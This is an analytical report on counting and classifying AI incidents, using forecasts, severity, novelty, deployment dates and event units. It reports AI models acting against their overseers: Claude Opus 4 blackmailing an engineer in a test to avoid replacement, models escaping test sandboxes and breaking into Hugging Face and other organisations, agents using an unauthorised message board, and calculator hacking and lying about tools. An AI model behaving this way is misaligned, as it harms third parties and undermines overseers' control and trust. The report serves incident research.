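An event can be severe without being a surprise. For example, a company that operates thousands of driverless cars could forecast three serious collisions in a year and then have three. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from *normal accident theory*, which implies that severe incidents are inevitable over time in complex systems. Drug regulators also treat "serious" and "unexpected" as separate questions about a side effect.

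CSET's early labels include a rough measure of expectation. The annotators marked 72 incidents as accidents, meaning that the harm very probably arose because the system acted unexpectedly. They marked only 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear. These counts suggest that harmful events may usually be surprises, though the annotators relied on the available evidence about each incident and did not systematically compare it with forecasts made before release. The sample is also small, and the growth of intentional misuse since 2021 makes it a poor guide to the present.

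The rule can also miss surprises that fall below the severity threshold. GPT-5.4's calculator hacking was about 21 times as common as OpenAI had forecast, but nobody has linked it to a serious injury. The bugs in Claude's serving software made answers worse for weeks but would probably not meet any of the thresholds in the table. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI admits its tests missed, would count only if someone could link it to serious harm to a user's health or another listed harm.

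### From six events to three

Severe events are rare enough that chance can easily produce an apparent trend. If one generation of models has 6 severe events and the next has 3 with the same amount of use, a developer could truthfully report a 50% reduction even though the underlying rate may not have changed.

If the underlying rate had not changed, each of the nine events would have been equally likely to fall in either generation, like nine tosses of a fair coin. The probability that the newer generation gets three or fewer is

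(1 + 9 + 36 + 84) / 512 ≈ 0.254.

A two-sided test also includes splits that are just as lopsided in the other direction, which gives a p-value of about 0.51. A difference at least this large would occur about half the time even if nothing had improved, so the fall from 6 to 3 is no evidence of better testing.

It isn't evidence against better testing either. If the true rate halved, from an average of 6 events to 3, the newer generation would still have about a 20% chance of at least as many events as the older one.

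A drop from 6 to 0 would give a p-value of about 0.03. An exact halving would need counts as large as 28 and 14 to bring the p-value below the usual limit of 0.05. If people had used the newer generation twice as much, the same counts of 6 and 3 would give a p-value of about 0.07, which is stronger evidence of a decline in the rate. These p-values assume that the events are independent. If one fault causes three deaths in a week and the rule counts them separately, the evidence is weaker than the p-value indicates.

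Researchers could get larger counts by combining data from several developers or years, but they would then learn less about any one release. They could also lower the threshold, which would add milder events that are easier to miss.

### Are severe events at least hard to miss?

Defenders of the rule can reply that a small count of real events is better than a large count that depends on what gets reported. A developer can keep quiet about a model's odd behaviour or patch it without telling anyone. A death or a power cut is much harder to hide, because police, hospitals, courts and newspapers keep records that the developer doesn't control. The incident databases are biased towards spectacular events, which is a serious flaw in a general survey of harm but helps a rule that counts only the worst ones.

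The best reason to keep a severity count alongside other counts is that it should be less affected by how open developers are about minor problems. If they become more open, the number of acknowledged surprises may jump, but the number of known deaths should hardly change.

A severity threshold works less well where the harm is obvious but the AI's part in it is not. Anyone can see that a driverless car hit someone, but when a person dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, someone has to find the conversations. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which AI systems had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two individual cases for 2024, both suicides, and six for 2025, which included self-harm and suicidal thoughts as well as suicides. The increase may mean that chatbots did more harm, or that more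 people were using them. It may also mean that more families knew to look for such conversations after the first lawsuits.

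## Counting only what was not known or forecast before release

Novelty, the last of the four criteria, is the closest to what people usually mean by a surprise. It is also the hardest to apply, because a researcher has to find out who knew what, and when.

### Four meanings of "new"

Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that it has emailed her landlord, when in fact it has sent nothing. People could call this behaviour new for any of four reasons:

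- It was *new to the world*. No one had publicly described a model doing it.
- It was *new to the developer*. Other companies had seen it, but this one had not.
- It was *absent from the release documents*. The developer's testers had seen it, but the developer left it out of the system card and everything else it published with the model.
- It was *known in kind but wrong in rate or severity*. The developer had written that the model would falsely claim to have sent an email about once in a million conversations, and it does so once in ten thousand.

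If a surprising behaviour was new only to the developer, its staff could have learned about it from other companies' reports. If the behaviour was known but missing from the release documents, the developer detected it in testing but failed to disclose it. If the forecast rate was wrong, the testers found the fault but misjudged how often users would encounter it.

Incident databases use "new" in another sense. According to Atherton and McGregor, editors at the AI Incident Database check novelty by looking for an existing record of the same event. A collision that the manufacturer had predicted would still be new if the database had no record of it.

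To judge whether testing has improved, one needs to know what was new to the developer. Outsiders can rarely see this, so the release documents are the practical substitute. But a developer that knew about a fault and didn't disclose it will look surprised, and one that copies a list of possible faults from its competitors' system cards will seem to have foreseen things it never tested for.

### The known-issue baseline

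The *known-issue baseline* is the set of dated documents a researcher uses to judge whether an event was new. For a chatbot, it could include the system card, the model spec, published reports about the previous model, and any forecasts the developer registered with an outside archive. It should probably also include users' complaints. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

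To record the baseline, the researcher has to save a copy of the company's documents on release day and note the date, because companies revise them. For example, Microsoft published an account of its responsible-AI work on the new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot that it launched in February 2023. One version, from Microsoft (2023), refers to the public release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March, so it can't be the launch-day text. A later version from Microsoft mentions a name change in November. A researcher who mistook either for the original could credit the company with a warning it added after the trouble started. Atherton and McGregor similarly tell researchers to record the date of any database export they use.

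A frozen baseline can still mislead a reader who already knows what happened. One safeguard is to mix descriptions of real events with invented ones and ask two people who don't know which are which to decide which events the baseline covers. If they find that it covers the invented events as often as the real ones, its warnings are probably too broad to count as predictions.

Williams and colleagues show how much a revision can matter even when researchers are careful. They compared their simulated forecasts for GPT-5.4 with estimates from OpenAI's older set of difficult prompts, in nine categories of disallowed content. Their first forecasts, made before the release, were more accurate than the estimates in seven categories (p = 0.13), and their revised forecasts were more accurate in eight (p = 0.006). After looking at the outcomes, they found and corrected an error in how they had calculated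 the older estimates. This reduced the count to six categories and gave a p-value of 0.047, which they do not treat as confirmation. Only the second and third results meet the usual 0.05 threshold.

Each release also needs its own baseline. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, so it was part of the baseline by the time of GPT-5.4. In actual use, it was about three times as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. A rule that counted only new kinds of behaviour would miss this increase. A developer could also lower its count of surprises by leaving a fault unrepaired, because the fault would already be known when the next model was released.

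### How drug regulators define "unexpected"

Drug regulators have had a rule of this kind since the 1990s. *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995) is FDA's publication of guideline E2A from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and drug companies. Under the guideline, a harmful reaction to a drug is *unexpected* if its nature or severity is not consistent with the product information. For a drug still in trials, that information is the Investigator's Brochure, which the company writes for the doctors who run the trials.

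Whether a reaction is *serious* is a separate question that depends on its outcome, such as death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Companies have to report a reaction quickly if it is both serious and unexpected. During trials, they have 7 days to notify regulators if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days otherwise. Serious reactions that are expected don't ordinarily need such a report. A researcher can do the same with AI by recording novelty and severity in separate fields, then counting only events that are both new and severe.

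The guideline also addresses how closely an event has to match the document, a problem for any novelty rule. If the brochure lists hepatitis and a patient develops fulminant hepatitis, a much more dangerous form, the reaction is unexpected. If it lists acute renal failure and a doctor reports interstitial nephritis, a specific kidney disease, that is also unexpected. For drugs already on the market, EMA (2006), from the European regulator, adds specificity and outcome to nature and severity as criteria for comparison. A revised version of that guideline still defines "serious" and "unexpected" under separate headings.

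A serious, expected reaction does not become "unexpected" when it becomes more frequent, but a company may have to notify regulators quickly if the increase is clinically important. The guideline sets no numerical threshold for "clinically important" and leaves it to medical judgement.

The guideline counts a reaction as "expected" only if someone has observed it before. A pharmacologist's prediction from the way the drug works is not enough. Applied strictly to AI, this rule would make flattery unexpected in a particular model until somebody had seen it there, even if someone had already argued that models trained on users' ratings tend to flatter people. The novelty criterion also accepts forecasts, which seems right for measuring surprise. A developer that correctly predicted a behaviour was not surprised by it, whereas drug regulators need to hear about a reaction that patients are having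 for the first time, even if a scientist predicted it.

Two other provisions are harder to apply to AI models. The same ingredient can have different expected reactions as a tablet and as an injection, and the company may keep separate brochures for them. By analogy, a warning about a model in a chat window should not automatically cover the same model working as a coding agent. The guideline also treats further cases of a reaction as unexpected until the company amends the brochure. Under the same approach, if a company were slow to update its system card, repeats of a single fault would each count as a new surprise, so the rule for variants must specify how to count repeats.

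### Warnings that are too vague to count

If any warning counted as a forecast, a developer could write "the model may produce errors" in every system card, and nothing would ever be unexpected. Drug regulators avoid this by counting a reaction as expected only if it matches the listed warning in nature and severity. For AI models, a warning should have to name the behaviour, the setting in which it occurs, and its approximate frequency. The table applies this standard to the tenant's email.

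| Warning in the system card | Does it cover the false claim about the email? |
|---|---|
| The model may produce errors | No. It names no particular behaviour |
| The model sometimes claims to have done things it has not done | Partly. It names the behaviour, but no setting or frequency |
| With an email tool, the model falsely claims to have sent a message in about 1 in 100,000 conversations | Yes, if the real rate is close to this |

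On the same reasoning, the impression of some testers that GPT-4o felt slightly off would not make its sycophancy expected.

The frequency requirement could turn most events into surprises, because system cards often report how a model did on difficult test prompts but say little about how often users will meet a problem. It is therefore better to record the behaviour, setting and frequency separately. A researcher can then publish one count of events whose behaviour was missing from the baseline, and another that also includes events whose behaviour was in the baseline but with the wrong setting or rate.

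One advantage of this strictness is that it doesn't reward secrecy. A developer that publishes nothing has an empty baseline, so everything its model does wrong counts as new, whereas the same silence would lower its total if researchers counted acknowledgements. The developer could publish hundreds of warnings, but each would need a frequency, and getting too many frequencies wrong would count as another kind of surprise.

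### Bing's Sydney persona

In February 2023, only days after Microsoft opened its new Bing to a limited group of users, some of them began to get hostile or disturbing answers. The chatbot told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, and that it was in love with him. According to GeekWire, Microsoft replied that problems tended to arise in sessions of 15 or more questions and that it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for social entertainment.

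It looked like a clear surprise. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*).

But a user in India had apparently discovered them in November 2022. On Microsoft's support forum, the user posted abusive replies from a chatbot called Sydney, which had turned rude after being compared with a robot named Sofia. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine but found they resembled the later ones. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that it had been testing in India since late 2020.

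*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) describes a forum user who asked Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely, and a customer service representative who seemed not to know what product they were discussing. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, first claimed that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

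The behaviour was not new to the world in February if the baseline includes earlier versions of the product. It should include them, because almost everything a new model did would be new if only observations of that exact model counted.

It is harder to say whether the behaviour was new to Microsoft. The company had received the complaint, but the people responsible for the chatbot apparently hadn't read it. If a forum complaint counts as knowledge, Microsoft gets credit for foreseeing the behaviour even if nobody responsible read the complaint. It is better to count the event as a surprise and record that Microsoft had received a report and missed it. That record would point to a fault Microsoft could fix without new tests. Matsakis argues that the executives could be forgiven for overlooking a few forum posts but should have known that chatbots tend to go off the rails. That may be fair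 criticism, but "chatbots go off the rails" is too vague to pass the test for warnings.

Researchers can't settle the matter from the documents without a copy of Microsoft's responsible-AI text from the launch. Willison (2023) linked to the forum thread in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, and in July 2025 he added a note that the forum had been taken down and only an archived copy remained. Without the archived copy, a researcher starting today might conclude that nobody had seen Sydney misbehave before February 2023.

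### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card that described a test in which the model played an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs by threatening to reveal the affair.

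The behaviour was news to the public and drew a lot of coverage, but Anthropic had found it in its own testing and disclosed it with the release. If public surprise were enough, Anthropic would have a post-deployment surprise counted against it because it ran a demanding test and published the result, while a company that skipped the test would not.

A real incident would be harder to classify. Suppose a business had given Claude Opus 4 access to its email, and the model had threatened a manager. The card described the behaviour and a setting in which it occurred. However, Anthropic's testers had constructed that scenario to leave the model few other options, so the 84% rate did not estimate how often this would happen in an ordinary office. Without a usable forecast for that setting, the threat would count as a surprise under the three-part test for warnings, though not as a new kind of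 behaviour.

| Meaning of "new" | Sydney, February 2023 | Claude Opus 4's blackmail, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New to the world | No, if the forum post is genuine and earlier versions count | Yes, until Anthropic published the card |
| New to the developer | Yes for the executives in charge, no if an unread complaint counts | No |
| Absent from the release documents | Depends on the launch-day text | No |
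| Wrong in rate or severity | No forecast to compare | No forecast for ordinary use |

### When the forecast gets the rate wrong

If a developer has published a frequency, a researcher can test it with a little arithmetic. Suppose it forecasts that a behaviour will occur once in 100,000 conversations, and people have 2 million conversations with the model. The expected number of cases is

λ = 2,000,000 / 100,000 = 20.

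Suppose the developer then finds 35. If the cases are independent and the forecast is right, the number of cases follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The probability of 35 or more is

P(X ≥ 35) = 1 − Σ e^(−20) · 20^k / k!  (summing k from 0 to 34) ≈ 0.0015.

That is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is still fairly convincing even if the developer made forecasts for 20 behaviours, in which case one might lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/20 = 0.0025 to allow for the number of comparisons.

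Now suppose people have 2 billion conversations. The forecast implies 20,000 cases, and the developer finds 20,600. The probability of a gap at least this large in this direction is only about 0.00001. This result is far more significant than the previous one because, with enough data, even a small forecast error becomes statistically significant. But the forecast was off by just 3%, and most developers would be very happy with it.

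The rule therefore also needs a minimum ratio, such as an observed rate at least 1.5 times the forecast. The 35 cases pass, with a ratio of 1.75, and the 20,600 fail, with 1.03. A minimum ratio isn't enough by itself, because small counts can exceed it by chance. If a forecast implies one case, three or more would turn up about 8% of the time, giving a ratio of at least 3.

The calculation treats the forecast as exact, which it rarely is. If the developer based its figure on 3 cases in 300,000 simulated conversations, the true rate could easily have been twice as high. Comparing 3 cases in 300,000 with 35 in 2 million gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.25, which is not good evidence that the rates differ. The cases may also not be independent, because a prompt that triggers the behaviour can spread on social media and thousands of people may then try it on the same afternoon.

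### OpenAI's forecasts for the GPT-5 series

In a December 2025 post on production evaluations, OpenAI researchers described the approach behind the most detailed published forecasts. Williams and colleagues refined its categories of misalignment for their larger study. They used GPT-5 Thinking to grade the simulated replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after release they ran the same graders on the new model's actual replies. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026.

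OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts can serve as a baseline, because the researchers made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively. Some of those retrospective forecasts would have been poor. For GPT-5.2, the simulation implied that disallowed sexual content would fall from 56.2 to 37.8 cases per 100,000 replies, but in actual use it rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

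For GPT-5.4, the number of surprises depends heavily on the minimum ratio. Of the 20 behaviours, nine were at least 1.5 times as common as forecast, five at least twice as common, three at least three times as common, and one, calculator hacking, more than ten times as common.

The number of surprises also depends on what the researcher compares the outcome with. A developer that publishes no forecast could be held to the simplest one, that the new model will behave like the old one. At a minimum ratio of 2, each baseline gives five surprises for GPT-5.4, but only three behaviours count as surprises under both. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies.

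| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Ratio to forecast | Ratio to GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
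| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Lying about tools, which means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result, became three times as common. The simulation had predicted this increase almost exactly, so it surprised only people who had assumed that nothing would change. The model's claims to have had experiences in the physical world became less common, which was an improvement for users, but this still counts as a surprise because a much larger drop had been forecast.

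A forecast-based count therefore depends on the forecaster as well as the model. Williams and colleagues could partly separate the two by having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the live product. These differences caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect reproduction of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in the software they used to generate replies, which they have since fixed.

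Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues report that it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 that were more stable. This pattern is useful for finding surprises, since a researcher looking for them cares most about the behaviours that change.

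A forecast can also look right in the second week after release and wrong in the sixth. In the earlier models, rates often varied more from week to week within one deployment than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this.

### Forecasts that are deliberately too high

A developer that wants to avoid surprises can forecast high rates. If it had predicted one case in 10,000 conversations instead of one in 100,000, it would have expected 200 cases in 2 million conversations, and the 35 that occurred would have seemed like a good result.

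Williams and colleagues use a scoring method that removes this incentive. If a developer forecasts the rate *p* and there are *K* cases in *N* conversations, the penalty is

L = −[K · ln(p) + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)].

The forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by giving the true rate. With 35 cases in 2 million conversations, the best forecast would have been 1.75 in 100,000. The forecast of 1 in 100,000 scores about 4.6 points worse, and the padded forecast of 1 in 10,000 about 104 points worse. A count of surprises should therefore appear beside a score like this, so readers can see whether a developer had few surprises because it understood its model or because it forecast high rates for every problem.

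### What outsiders can forecast

Researchers outside a company can't replay its private conversations, but they can use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried this with WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misaligned behavior in those replies with the rates in actual use.

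OpenAI reports that forecasts from WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. That is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the rate in deployment, so an outsider with access to the model might have caught it before release.

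WildChat worked badly for agentic behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger in six categories, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, than in the others. The volunteers in 2023 mostly had short chats, which contain little of the long, tool-heavy work people now give models. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues instead simulated the tools, using 120,000 sessions by OpenAI's own employees. They used this method to publish predictions for GPT-5.5, and these predictions would be a useful baseline if OpenAI also published the rates after release.

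Outsiders can register a forecast of those rates before release, but only the developer can count what happens in private conversations afterwards. An independent forecast is still useful because it sets an expectation that the developer can't revise later.

Replaying conversations also can't measure very rare behaviours. OpenAI puts the limit for its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* instead estimates the probability that each query will produce the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so the method can extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment. The paper reports successful forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as were tested, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. A developer could use this to forecast whether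 at least one user is likely to get a dangerous answer, which for some behaviours matters more than the average rate.

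## Where deployment begins and what counts as one event

All four criteria apply to events after release. Some of the most alarming AI behaviour of 2026 happened during tests, in some cases with models that nobody intended to release, so a count based on any of the four can miss it.

The definition of a release, which requires only users outside the team that built the model, leaves room for at least three starting dates:

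- *Public release* is the day customers or the general public can first use the model.
- *Internal use* begins when the developer's own staff start using the model.
- *Outside access* begins with the first run in which the model can reach real systems that belong to someone else, even if the run is only a test.

### What each starting date would count in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced five days later that its own models were responsible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, played a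 smaller part, but its agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

A public-release rule gives the research model a score of zero because the model has no release date. GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to classify because customers could already use it, but OpenAI ran this test with the model's refusals reduced and without the filters it uses in its products. The rule has to specify whether it covers everything a released model does or only what it does in the form customers get.

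A rule that dates deployment from first internal use has to specify whether testing counts as use. If it does, every fault that a red team provokes becomes a post-deployment surprise, and the developers that test most will look worst. If it doesn't, the research model's part in the intrusion is again not counted.

An outside-access rule counts the whole intrusion if it is based on the access the models actually had. OpenAI had not enabled internet access in many of the research model's training runs, but an agent obtained it on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. Under a rule based on the access OpenAI intended, deployment would never have begun.

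The news from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and other credentials from one organisation and reached several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, stopped once it concluded its target was real. The earliest incidents date from April.

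OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release because of safety concerns after internal tests, The Irish Times reported.

| Case | Public release | Internal use | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: research model | Not counted | Counted only if a test is a use | Counted |
| Hugging Face: GPT-5.6 Sol | Counted only if the rule covers tests of released models | Counted only if the rule covers tests | Counted |
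| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Counted only if the test came after release and the rule covers it | Counted only if the rule covers tests | Counted |
| Anthropic: research model | Not counted | Counted only if a test is a use | Counted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not counted | Counted only if a test is a use | Counted only if a test reached a real outside system |

Under a public-release rule that covers only the product customers get, the count is zero in every row. Someone relying on that rule could report that 2026 was a quiet year, even though two leading developers had discovered that their models were breaking into other people's computers.

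Restricted releases also make it harder to define when deployment begins. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public but gave an industry consortium access for defensive work, according to OECD's *Anthropic Restricts Release of Claude Mythos AI Over Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). The consortium's members were outside users, and the model could have surprised them as easily as anyone. It would be better to count deployment from the date the first outside customer gets access, and to record the date of general release separately.

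### When "we caught it in testing" is a good answer

Developers can reply that evaluations are meant to find problems before users do. If every alarming test result counted as a surprise, a developer could improve its record by testing less. This is a good reply for GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI found the problem itself and did not release the model to the public. It also applies to Claude Opus 4's blackmail, which Anthropic provoked in a test involving a fictional company.

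It doesn't work when the test harms someone who never agreed to take part. Hugging Face had to contain an attack on its servers, and the owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude's package had no part in Anthropic's evaluation.

The reply is also weak if the developer didn't catch the problem promptly and on its own. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it before OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July. Anthropic found its own incidents, but about three months after the earliest ones, and only because another company's accident prompted it to look.

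Sometimes the developer had a warning and did not act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access and an agent leaving messages for other agents. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Microsoft's unread complaint about Sydney was a similar failure.

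Anthropic makes a stronger version of the reply, arguing that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what Claude did in these tests. If so, the incidents don't belong in a count of what customers experience. They are still evidence of how well a developer can predict its models and control its tests, since neither company had expected an evaluation to reach a third party's servers.

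A reasonable rule would treat a behaviour as a test result rather than a surprise if the test was meant to look for it and the developer found it before it affected anyone else. California's SB 53 similarly counts deception only when it occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, but not the hacking of Hugging Face.

These events should not be included in a count of surprises per release, because some of the models have no release. Researchers could keep a second count, by developer and calendar month, of events in which an unreleased or specially configured model affected outside systems. Without it, a developer could reduce its total by keeping models in-house for longer. There may be enough of these events to make a second count worthwhile. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause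 investigations*, the research organisation METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

### One intrusion, eleven entries

After deciding when to start counting, the researcher needs to decide what counts as one event. Atherton and McGregor tell editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) to attach all reports about the same event to a single record by default. An article in a second newspaper, a lawsuit or an apology is usually more evidence about the same event. AIID editors have attached at least 12 reports to a single record of the Hugging Face intrusion.

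The OECD's monitor (AIM) adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage of the same incident can become a separate event. At least eleven AIM entries dated from 21 July to 27 August describe the Hugging Face intrusion, in whole or in part. The first was OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). Of two more entries dated 28 July, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) adds four other platforms, and OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) adds a customer of a cloud company.

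Later entries focused less and less on the break-in. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) mainly covers OpenAI's decision to pause some of its work, which an AIID editor would record as a response. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) adds an investigation by the state of Alabama.

The AIM also wrongly merges separate events. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) combines events at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot in one entry. There is no reason to expect splitting and merging to cancel out, because a famous event will produce more follow-up articles than an obscure one. A heavily covered model can therefore appear to cause more incidents than one that does the same things unnoticed.

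### Repeats and campaigns

Even with reports attached to events, the number of events depends on what counts as one. Anthropic published one disclosure about three incidents, which involved six test runs and, in one of them, 15 systems belonging to outsiders. A table could list any of these numbers as the number of "events".

The AIID treats some repeats of a known incident as variants. McGregor and colleagues originally required a variant to have the same causes, involve the same system and produce similar harms. Atherton and McGregor now require only "substantially similar" causes. If the system is unknown in either event, or the mechanism differs substantially, they advise editors to link the two records as related incidents. By this standard, Anthropic's three incidents are probably related incidents, because each involved a different model. The four Opus 4.7 runs against the same organisation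 look like one incident.

McGregor and colleagues also proposed numbering variants after a decimal point, so that AIID:500.3 would be the third variant of incident 500. A researcher could then count either whole numbers or every variant, and state which. But editors sometimes give a repeat its own incident number, for instance when listing it as a variant would obscure a different location or response, so counting whole numbers does not give an exact count of distinct causes.

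Campaigns create a risk of double counting. The AIID can treat a coordinated operation as one incident if it has the same actors, tools, targets and objective. Editors can also create a separate record for part of the operation if that part is useful to find on its own and has, for example, its own victim or date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* mentions a record for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, and records for wider Russian disinformation campaigns. Having both helps people search the database, but anyone adding up records has to choose one level, or the same deepfake may count twice.

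Where a single event starts and ends can depend on who is defining it. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only what happened from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board that week. But according to OpenAI's timeline, an agent left the first such message on 12 May, and agents gained control of one of the company's computing clusters on 19 July. A researcher could reasonably count all of this as one ten-week event, or count the attacks on Hugging Face and OpenAI separately.

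### One fault, three news stories and forty users

Suppose an update to an email assistant makes it send private drafts to everyone in the user's address book. This happens to 40 users before the developer fixes it. Newspapers cover the story that week, again two weeks later when the developer apologises, and a third time when a regulator opens an inquiry.

| Unit | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
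| Fault | 1 | How many separate things the tests missed |
| Wave of coverage | 3 | How often the story returned to the news |
| Affected user | 40 | How many people the fault reached |

An AIID editor would probably create one record and attach all the articles to it. The AIM could produce three entries because the waves are more than four days apart, although its check for similar events might merge some of them. A survey of users could find all 40.

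The fault is the best unit for judging pre-release tests, since a single better test could have prevented all 40 leaks. But a fault that affects four million people still counts as one, so reports should also give the number of affected users. Counting news stories is useful mainly for studying journalism.

Researchers who count faults may have to revise the count as they learn the causes. In 2025, Claude's users experienced one decline in quality that turned out to be three bugs, so a researcher would have had to record one event and split it later. Complaints that seem unrelated can also turn out to have the same cause and need to be merged.

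### Which date to use

An event may happen in one month, come to light in another and reach court a year later. Atherton and McGregor give AIID editors an order of preference:

1. the date of the harmful event;
2. the first harm in an ongoing episode;
3. the earliest identifiable event in a bounded series;
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, if nobody can establish when the event itself happened;
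5. the first public report of harm;
6. the publication date of the main source, as a last resort.

The AI Incident Database dates the Hugging Face intrusion to 11 July, which its editors inferred from Hugging Face's statement about activity during the weekend before the disclosure. OpenAI's later timeline supports that date, since it shows agents extracting credentials from Hugging Face's servers that day. The AIM's dates are less consistent. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) gives 11 to 13 July, but OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), dated a day later, puts the hack on 22 July, after OpenAI had announced it.

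A difference of eleven days rarely matters in an annual total, but longer delays can change quarterly counts. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April and the company disclosed them on 30 July, so they belong to the second quarter by event date and the third by disclosure date. A second-quarter count completed on 1 July would have left them out. Event dates are better for studying models, but the researcher has to keep revising old totals as new information arrives.

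Some events have no clear start or end date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. According to *Lessons for Editors*, it is unclear when the problematic parts of the algorithm came into use or when the harm to families ended. The best available start date may be that of the first documented accusation, with a note that the real start was probably earlier.

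### Which version was responsible

To compare releases, a researcher also has to assign each event to one of them, and early information can be misleading. On 21 July, GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model OpenAI named in connection with the Hugging Face intrusion, so a hasty researcher might have added the whole event to Sol's record. By 26 August, OpenAI was attributing most of it to the unreleased research model. The next day, OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the intrusion to trials of a new mode for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, which doesn't match OpenAI's account.

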